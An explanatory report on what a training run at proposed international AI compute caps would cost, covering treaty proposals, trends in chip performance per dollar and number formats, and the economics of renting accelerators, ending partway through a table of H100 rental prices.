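# Falling hardware costs and the price of training AI up to a fixed compute cap

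## What a training-compute cap is and how to price a run under it

A training-compute cap is a rule against training an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Researchers who fear catastrophe from very capable AI systems have proposed such caps as the core of an international agreement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals remain "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

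A cap would limit how much computing a training run may use, but the price of that computing would keep changing. If chips keep delivering more operations per dollar, mid-sized states and ordinary firms will eventually be able to afford a run that only rich companies can afford when the cap takes effect. A capped run is one that uses all the computing the cap allows, and a late entrant is a state or firm that starts large-scale training after the leaders have reached the cap. The date when late entrants can pay for a capped run matters to anyone negotiating a cap, because each one is another party to persuade or watch.

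### Training compute and the chips that supply it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train one, a computer passes data through the network, measures how far the output is from its target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion operations. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a run.

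Developers train large models on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor supply data fast enough to keep it busy. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and the H100's peak doubles with 8-bit numbers. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. With its peak rounded to 990 trillion, an H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840.

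No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Cloud companies rent accelerators by the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour. People who track the cost of the hardware itself usually follow price-performance, the peak speed that one dollar of hardware buys.

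### Why a cap counts operations

A rule aimed directly at dangerous abilities would fit the purpose better, but it would be hard to apply in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, explains why in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can calculate the number of operations before a run starts, and so is unlikely to exceed a compute cap by accident. Inspectors who monitor the chips can check the total. Training compute also correlates reasonably well with what a model can do, and directly with the resources that training takes, so a cap in FLOP implies a price.

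One practical reason to regulate training and not the use of finished models is that training requires much larger sites. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a single cluster of a few to run. Inspectors can watch a modest number of very large sites, but they would struggle to watch every small one.

Training compute is only a loose measure of a model's capability, and MIRI acknowledges most of its weaknesses. Good data and algorithms can make a smaller run yield a stronger model than a larger run with poor ones. Researchers understand computing spent in the main phase of training much better than computing spent afterward or while a model is working on an answer. Some questions about how to count operations also remain open. Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even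 a limit below current practice would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

### The caps that researchers have proposed

The most detailed proposal also comes from MIRI. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

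- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans the run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and hand over an estimate of its size, with access to all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, must approve it in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can order a pause.
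- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

Owners of models that predate the treaty may keep using them, whatever their size, but may add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The technical body could also grant exceptions, including some above the ceiling, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

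The draft also defines what counts as an operation, which affects the price. Inspectors would count the operations performed, in whatever number format the developer chose, or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore gains no extra allowance, but the same number of operations takes less time on the chip.

MIRI proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP because it says nobody knows where danger begins, so the limit should be below the models of the time, which it considered not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The margin also allows for algorithms improving before a treaty comes into force, which would let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model. MIRI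 still describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available at the start, is too little to produce superintelligence.

Other proposals would set the cap much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found numerical thresholds in four. Scher and colleagues have the lowest ban, at 10^24 FLOP. The "Pause Button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would both require a licence from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit runs only above 10^27 FLOP. The proposed bans therefore span a factor of a thousand.

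Two of the plans limit computing speed as well as the size of a training run. Miotti and colleagues set a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre sets one of 10^20 FLOP/s for running models. If the 10^19 ceiling applies to a whole training cluster, it would constrain training long before the cap of 10^27 FLOP did. At 40% utilization, a cluster at that ceiling would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP and would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 in one year. That is one reason to price a run of 10^26 FLOP, although none of the four proposals sets its ban at that level.

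FLOP thresholds in existing laws and bills trigger extra requirements for large models. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, but may still train and sell the model. In the United States, Senate bill S.2938 defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. That definition determines which systems fall under a risk evaluation scheme. These thresholds add paperwork and testing to a large run, but they do not stop the leaders from making the next run larger. A cap does, and this is why it matters for late entrants.

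Much of the political debate in late 2026 has moved to limits on capability. In September, US legislators Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own description, models already in use have that capacity. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, among other options, letting companies automate their AI research only with models that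 finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Anyone can work out in advance what a training run at a FLOP cap would cost, but nobody can do so for a run at these limits, because none of these rules on its own fixes the size of a run.

### The price of a capped run

The calculation needs the cap and three facts about the hardware:

cost = cap / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

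The expression in brackets is the number of useful operations one accelerator completes in an hour, which has 3,600 seconds. Dividing the cap by this number gives the GPU-hours the run needs, and multiplying those by the hourly price gives the cost in dollars.

An H100 at 40% utilization completes 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10^18, useful operations in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 702,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $2.1 million at $3 each. The cost rises in proportion to the cap.

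| Cap (FLOP) | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | H100s needed to finish in about 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 702,000 | $2.1 million | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | 7.02 million | $21 million | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | 70.2 million | $211 million | 100,000 |
| 10^27 | 702 million | $2.1 billion | 1,000,000 |

If utilization stays the same, the number of chips changes how long the run takes but not how much it costs. A hundred H100s would finish the 10^24 run in about 293 days for the same $2.1 million. In practice, developers will wait only so long for a run to finish. With 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, the run would take five years on these assumptions.

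The $3 is a round figure for the arithmetic, not an estimate of current rents. At $2 an hour the 10^24 run costs $1.4 million, and at $4 it costs $2.8 million. Cost is inversely proportional to utilization, so a team that manages only 20% pays double. Any obstacle or advantage can enter the calculation as a cost multiplier, the factor by which it changes the price of a capped run. If a buyer in a restricted state (a country whose buyers need a licence for advanced US-controlled chips, or cannot get one) pays twice the going rate for each GPU-hour, the multiplier is 2 and the bill at 10^24 rises to $4.2 million.

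MIRI gives a lower price for a run at its ceiling, "around a million dollars". Most of the difference comes from assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. The treaty paper's cost estimates also use October 2025 rents for Nvidia's newer B200 chip. With the same arithmetic and utilization, the H100 calculation, still at $3 an hour, gives about 281,000 GPU-hours and $840,000. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic cuts the cost by a factor of 2, and raising utilization from 40% to 50% cuts it by a factor of 1.25. Scher and colleagues call these settings "realistic but optimistic", and the saving from 8-bit arithmetic depends on a team that can train well at the lower precision. The 16-bit, 40% baseline is more cautious for a newcomer.

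The same formula gives the price of the further training that the draft treaty would allow on older models. At the baseline, the limit of 10^23 FLOP comes to about $211,000. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose original training took more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A late entrant could start from one of these models, which took more compute than it could legally use to train its own from scratch, and spend a tenth of the price of a capped run on adapting it. For some buyers that would be better value than a capped run, though they would have to accept the original developer's choices about design and training.

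All these figures cover one successful run. The programme cost, which adds experiments, failed runs, staff and data, is higher.

### Who gains when compute gets cheaper

It would be natural to expect falling prices to erode the lead of the richest developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that in general they do not, and their model shows why. Let i be the dollars a developer invests in training compute, b the operations those dollars buy, and p the performance of the resulting model on some hard measure, such as its error rate on test data. Hardware prices determine how dollars become operations, b = f_h(i). Algorithms determine how operations become performance, p = f_a(b). Together they give

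p = f_a(f_h(i))

and both functions improve over time.

Better chips and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. Together, they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model than before, for rich and poor developers alike.

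Pilz and colleagues describe how a new capability spreads through three groups: large investors, secondary actors with moderate budgets, and individuals. Large investors reach it first. Secondary actors can afford it later, and individuals later still, but by then the large investors have moved on to something better. This simple version assumes that each group's spending stays constant and that everyone has the same access to improvements. Relaxing those assumptions mostly helps the leaders, who have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their algorithms and chip designs to themselves.

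If performance has a ceiling, leaders stop gaining once they reach it, while the access effect continues and smaller developers catch up. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains are worth almost nothing. A voice-controlled device that has to recognise a fixed list of commands does not become more useful when its model learns rare words. Leaders may still keep their customers out of habit or because switching products is awkward. Where developers compete directly, as in algorithmic trading, a very small edge can still bring large rewards.

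A training-compute cap is a legal limit on b, the number of operations, so a developer gets the lesser of what its money buys and what the cap allows. Consider a leader with $1 billion and an entrant with $10 million, both paying baseline prices. The leader can afford 4.7 × 10^26 operations and the entrant 4.7 × 10^24. Without a cap, halving hardware prices doubles both figures, and the leader's run stays a hundred times larger. Under a cap of 10^25, the leader's run is only about twice the size of the entrant's before prices fall. After prices halve, the entrant can afford 9.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as the leader is allowed. Further price cuts can't take either run above the cap.

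Cheaper hardware no longer lets a developer already at the cap do a bigger run, but the access effect is undiminished because each doubling in the operations a dollar buys halves the price of a run at the cap. Better algorithms change what a capped run yields but not its hardware price.

A leader with private algorithms or better data would train a better model than its rivals with the same 10^24 operations, unless restrictions on research, of the kind Scher and colleagues want, held everyone to the same published methods. The leader could still spend its spare money on experiments, several capped runs instead of one, and more chips for running the finished models. If the cap is below the compute used for the largest existing models, the leader also keeps the larger models it has already trained.

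Barnett expects that governments would have to lower the legal cap as algorithms improve, given estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Each tenfold cut in the cap also cuts the cost of a run at the cap tenfold. Lowering the cap to limit capability would therefore let more buyers afford the most powerful permitted run.

A legal cap limits only those who comply with it. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that starts well behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap, which brings it roughly level with the leading signatories. Nothing in the hardware would prevent it from going past the cap. Finke recommends letting a signatory withdraw from the agreement on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that signatories could respond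 in time.

The fewer chips a run needs, the harder it is to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites and other methods can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100s if the owner doesn't try to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about that many chips to finish in a month. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a tenth as many to finish in the same time, and faster chips reduce the number further.

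## How fast computing performance per dollar has improved

Price-performance, the peak speed that a dollar of hardware buys, has grown by about 26% to 49% a year, according to several estimates made since 2022. If rents follow purchase prices, a training run at the compute cap would become about ten times cheaper over a decade at the low rate and more than fifty times cheaper at the high rate.

### What the studies measured

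In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published an early large study of price-performance in graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip from which most accelerators descend. It combined two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each chip's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Previous estimates of the doubling time for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

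Doubling times differed for smaller groups within the sample. For 26 models common in machine-learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI suspected that this figure reflected researchers moving to better GPUs over time, and treated 2.5 years as more reliable. The GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in any given month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years.

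Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) focused on chips that had been used to train notable models. Using inflation-adjusted prices for 33 of them, it estimated that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, again for 32-bit numbers. Some chips, such as Google's, could only be rented, so Epoch AI estimated their prices from rental rates, assuming that the cloud company kept a 40% margin.

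Developers now train large models on data-center chips using 16-bit or shorter numbers, so a 32-bit trend is a poor guide to their costs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, with launch prices for 68. Peak 16-bit speed rose 62.3% a year and launch prices rose 14.8%, so speed per dollar rose 40.8% a year. Speed per watt of rated power grew faster, at 55.4% a year for the top GPU of each year, because power ratings rose more slowly than prices. If both trends continue, the cost of a run will shift from electricity toward buying chips.

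Epoch AI's newest series follows what buyers spend instead of what manufacturers launch. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it adds up the peak performance of the chips sold and divides the total by their price:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Chips on which buyers spend a lot weigh heavily in the result. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives that rate.

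| Study | Chips | Performance measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Same, machine-learning GPUs | 26 | 32-bit speed | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Same, best value each month | 57 | 32-bit speed | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | 32-bit speed | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
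| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 years |

### Gains arrive with new generations of chips

The improvement since 2023 came almost entirely in one burst, so an annual rate makes it look steadier than it was. The averages below are based on Epoch AI's figures for spending on each chip, where 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's, and here refers to the GB200 and GB300.

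| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. Buyers were spending most of their money on the H100 and the similar H200, and Epoch AI estimates that their price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar then began roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched, and average performance per dollar rose by less than 3% from the previous quarter.

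The fitted rate depends heavily on the dates chosen, because the data cover only three years and include one big jump. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone is about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because the first quarter lies well above the line. A late entrant should expect the hardware price of a capped run to stay almost flat for a year or more, then fall by half within about a year when a new generation of hardware becomes available in quantity.

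### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's current pages give two different rates. *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, while its dashboard gives a doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023. Part of the gap comes from the different periods, and the rest comes from how each study measures prices and performance.

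Prices are hard to establish because Nvidia usually announces no official retail price for its top data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices from public databases and websites, and had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis. Epoch AI's 2026 series uses estimates of what buyers paid, based on reported transactions, order values and executives' statements, and covers only the accelerator card or module. Epoch AI has also published a comparison that divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so it includes the cost of the server and the links between its chips.

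The measured rate of improvement also depends on whether a study follows the average chip or the best one. The average across sales can rise even when the best chip does not improve, because buyers are still moving away from older models. Google's TPU v6e offered the best value in the 2026 series from its first sales in the third quarter of 2024, and its performance per dollar hardly changed afterward, while the average more than doubled. The series prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, so an outside buyer would get less performance per dollar. Among Nvidia's chips, performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly for each year's fastest model than for the full range, because the fastest models' launch prices rose 22.7% a year.

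Inflation accounts for a few percentage points of the difference between the two estimates. Epoch AI adjusts prices for inflation in its 2026 series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use the dollars of each launch year. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's rate would be 45% instead of 49%, and the lower rate is the better one for a budget that doesn't rise with inflation.

The choice of number format has a larger effect. Epoch AI's earlier studies fitted separate trends for ordinary arithmetic circuits and for the specialized ones that now do most AI training. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single trend to whichever is faster, arguing that the two kinds compete for the same space on the chip. They also include only Nvidia's data-center GPUs, while Epoch AI covered some 170 devices of many kinds. Together these choices raise the estimated annual growth in 16-bit speed from 36% to 62%, and in 16-bit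 speed per dollar from 30% to 41%.

TPP can overstate the performance of a chip that is unusually fast in one number format, even though it is meant to put all formats on one scale. Epoch AI rates the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The P100 performs about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 300, so the GB300's TPP would have to be about 60,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues give speeds for the closely related B300 that imply a TPP of 36,000 with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and 56,000 with 4-bit numbers. The 200-fold figure therefore appears to be based on the GB300's 4-bit speed, which doesn't help a team that trains in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

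The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, so its speed rating affects the trend. Using its 16-bit speed instead lowers the average for that quarter from 2.3 to about 1.9, and the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower rate is close to the rate for Nvidia's data-center GPUs since 2007 and to the 39% in Epoch AI's 2023 study, although the treatment of inflation differs. For operations of a fixed width, 40% a year summarizes the evidence better than 49%.

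### Where the gains come from

Manufacturers have kept fitting more transistors, which are tiny switches, onto each chip. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, the number on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.9 years, while clock speed, the number of cycles per second, showed no significant change. Chips also grew larger until they reached the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. In the Blackwell generation, Nvidia joins two pieces of silicon, called dies, into one GPU. This raises the speed of each GPU more than its speed per dollar, because the buyer pays for both dies.

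Transistor counts grew more slowly than peak speed, so designers must also have got more arithmetic out of each transistor. The biggest step came in 2017, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add blocks of numbers. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle, while each of the first tensor cores performed 64 of each by multiplying two four-by-four blocks and adding a third. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that tensor cores and hardware support for 16-bit numbers together raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. Nvidia has since taken chip space from other functions and used it for AI arithmetic. Its B300, for example, has very little capacity for the 64-bit arithmetic that some scientific work needs.

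Shorter numbers are the other major source of improvement. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers takes up less of the chip than one for 16-bit numbers, and each number takes half as long to fetch from memory. On average, the machine-learning chips in Epoch AI's 2023 study ran about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 13 times faster with 8-bit numbers, and 18 times faster with 4-bit numbers. Much of the 8-fold speedup comes from the tensor cores themselves. Below 16 bits, halving the width of the numbers roughly doubles the speed.

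Claims of very rapid progress often don't adjust for this change of format. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, which implies 138% a year. He compared 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the B200. The B200 figure also included a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros, which works only when the zeros follow a set pattern. Without the shorter numbers (a factor of about 4) and the skipped zeros (a factor of 2), the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. That is still very fast, but it measures speed per chip and doesn't account for the rise in price.

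The same issue affects a more modest comparison by Epoch AI, which reports that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. The H100 cost about six times as much and is about 52 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic, so its 16-bit performance per dollar is a little under nine times as high. The figure of 17 fits if the H100 is using 8-bit numbers and the P100 16-bit ones. Over the six years between the two chips, performance per dollar grew about 43% a year using the 16-bit comparison and 60% a year using Epoch AI's figure.

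### What shorter numbers do to the price of a capped run

For a cap that counts operations whatever their width, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the higher figure can be the right one. Nvidia's B300 illustrates how much a developer can save by switching to shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its peak speed as 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, a capped run would take this many GPU-hours:

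| Number format | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 309,000 | 3.09 million | 30.9 million |
| 8-bit | 154,000 | 1.54 million | 15.4 million |
| 4-bit | 49,600 | 496,000 | 4.96 million |

At any given hourly price, the 4-bit run costs about a sixth as much as the 16-bit run. An H100 working in 16-bit numbers would need 702,000 hours to reach the smallest of these caps, 14 times as many as a B300 working in 4-bit numbers. The newer chip accounts for a factor of about 2.3, and the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of about 6.

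The real saving would probably be smaller. When arithmetic speeds up more than data delivery, utilization falls because the chip spends more time waiting for data. Shorter numbers are also less exact, so a run may produce a weaker model from the same number of operations. Some of the work in training also usually stays at higher precision.

Negotiators could remove the discount by weighting each operation by its bit width, as TPP does. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a cap equivalent to 10^24 16-bit operations would allow 2 × 10^24 8-bit operations. These would take 309,000 hours on a B300, the same as the 16-bit run, so switching to 8-bit numbers would no longer lower the price. But the developer would get twice as many operations, and possibly a stronger model. A 4-bit run could use 4 × 10^24 operations and would take only 198,000 hours, because the B300 is more than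 twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Counting every operation in full, as Scher and colleagues do, limits the amount of training more strictly but lets more buyers afford it.

Developers take several years to adopt a new number format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identifies the formats used to train 272 notable models. The two main 16-bit formats were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it would become standard by around 2028. Four-bit training could come next, though in 2025 Epoch AI still considered it a challenge to keep stable. Leading developers tend to adopt new formats early and publish few details, so the data may understate adoption.

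Each switch to a smaller number format lowers the price of an operation only once. If hardware improves by 40% a year, an operation becomes about 2.7 times cheaper in three years. If the team also moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in that time, it becomes 5.5 times cheaper, which looks like growth of 76% a year. For that rate to continue, the number width would have to halve again every three years, but Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" now that common formats use 8 or 4 bits. It is safer to project hardware improvement at 40% a year and treat each change of format as a separate discount.

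### How much further chips can improve

Even 40% a year may be hard to sustain. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because many of the gains came from techniques that may soon yield less, such as using number formats with fewer bits and combining several dies in one package.

Physical limits leave room for large gains, at least in energy efficiency. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips built with today's standard transistor technology could perform at most 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times more than processors at the time. The estimate was intended to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. At its peak speed and rated power of 1,100 watts, the B300 performs about 1.3 × 10^13 operations per joule, roughly 370 times below that limit. If speed per watt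 kept improving at the 55% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, chips would reach the limit in about 13 years. At the roughly 40% a year that Epoch AI gives for leading chips, they would take about 18.

This limit would not stop anyone from reaching a cap. Ho and colleagues expect training runs to need radically different technology only above about 10^35 FLOP, a hundred million times the highest proposed cap. The limit also doesn't set a minimum price for chips, which could still get cheaper to make after their energy efficiency stopped improving.

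Transistors may stop shrinking sooner. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumed they can get no smaller than roughly a single silicon atom, and forecast that GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second. AMD's MI325X, released in 2024, already reaches 1.6 × 10^14, according to Epoch AI's hardware data. If speed keeps growing at the 36% a year in the same data, chips would reach the top of the forecast range around 2030. The forecast concerns ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and tensor cores using shorter numbers already run well above that range. They raise the level at which chips would stop improving, but only until designers have used up the gains from specialization and shorter numbers.

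Practical obstacles also arise long before chips reach these physical limits. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a ten-year outlook on AI hardware, finds that AI work uses energy and time mainly to access memory outside the processor, and that the difficulty of delivering power and removing heat already limits performance. Stacking chips in layers shortens the distance data has to travel but makes the heat harder to remove.

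The economic limit is closer than the physical ones, because rising chip prices already offset much of the gain in speed. If 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year, as in Epoch AI's trend without tensor cores, while launch prices kept rising 14.8% a year, speed per dollar would grow about 18% a year and take four years to double. Chip prices might not keep rising at that rate, since part of the price is the seller's margin, which competition could reduce.

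For a large cap, the slower of these rates adds more than a decade to the time it takes for training to become 100 times cheaper. At the baseline used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $211 million. If rents fell at the same rate as hardware costs and the number format stayed the same, the run would cost $2.1 million after about 14 years if performance per dollar grew 40% a year, or about 27 years if it grew 18% a year.

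## What an hour of accelerator time costs, and why it rose in 2026

A state or firm that wants to do a single training run up to the cap will usually rent accelerators, since the run may take a month and the chips last for years. In 2026 rents rose on both old and new chips, even though newer chips did more arithmetic per dollar of purchase price. If rents followed that hardware trend, each new generation of chips would make the run cheaper.

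### The parts of an hourly rent

A company that rents out a chip has to recover the purchase price before the chip becomes obsolete, pay interest on the money borrowed to buy it, pay for electricity and a building, and keep the machines running. Any rent beyond these costs is profit.

Nvidia's B200, for example, cost about $40,000 in late 2025, according to Temple 8, an investor's blog. The other inputs are round assumptions. Each chip needs another $15,000 of server, network and storage equipment, lasts five years, and then has no resale value. Customers pay for 90% of the hours. The owner borrows 75% of the purchase price and repays the loan in equal monthly instalments over five years. Each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 2 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The building costs $150 a month per kilowatt, and staff and repairs cost 4% of the hardware price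 each year.

| Part of the rent, per hour sold | Borrowing at 7% | Borrowing at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| Interest | $0.20 | $0.45 |
| Electricity | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Building | $0.46 | $0.46 |
| Operation | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Total cost | $2.52 | $2.77 |
| Profit at a rent of $3.68 | $1.16 | $0.91 |

The $3.68 rent is the April 2026 figure for the B200 in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that publishes several rental indexes. Depreciation is more than half of the cost, so the cost depends heavily on how long the chip stays useful. A life of four years instead of five would add 35 cents an hour, more than the increase in the interest rate from 7% to 15% adds.

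Both borrowing rates are realistic. CoreWeave, a large "neocloud" (a company that mainly rents out AI chips), pays about 7% on 96% of its debt, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*. It gets that rate because customers with top credit ratings have already signed for most of the capacity. Investors who buy its ordinary bonds want 15% to 16%. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that the same kind of bond yielded about 10% in July.

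If owners passed the higher rate on in full, the extra 25 cents would add about $77,000 to the price of a 10^24 FLOP run on B200s, multiplying it by about 1.1. Interest does more damage to owners with thin margins. In the model of Nishball and colleagues, raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts the owner's pre-tax margin from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%. CoreWeave's accounts look worse than those of the owner in this model. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists quarterly revenue of $2,575 million, an operating loss of $49 million and an interest bill of $640 million, a quarter of revenue. In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of 39 cents on each dollar of revenue.

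Financing has a larger effect on rents through the kind of contract it allows. Lenders have mostly wanted a five-year contract backed by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft before they pay for a cluster. Neoclouds therefore sign five-year deals, which leaves few chips for anyone who wants them for a year or less, such as a late entrant with a single training run to do. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year terms in mid-2026, and some of those wanted the whole contract paid in advance.

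Nvidia has begun to guarantee neoclouds a minimum rent so that they can borrow without a customer on a five-year contract. In return, Nvidia takes part of any rent above the minimum. In one illustration by Nishball and colleagues, a customer pays $6.75 an hour in the first year, of which the neocloud keeps $5.52 and Nvidia gets $1.23.

### From the 2023 shortage to the 2026 one

SemiAnalysis has the longest public price history for the H100. Its composite index averages prices across the cloud market, and its one-year figures give the middle half of the contract prices it surveyed.

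| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
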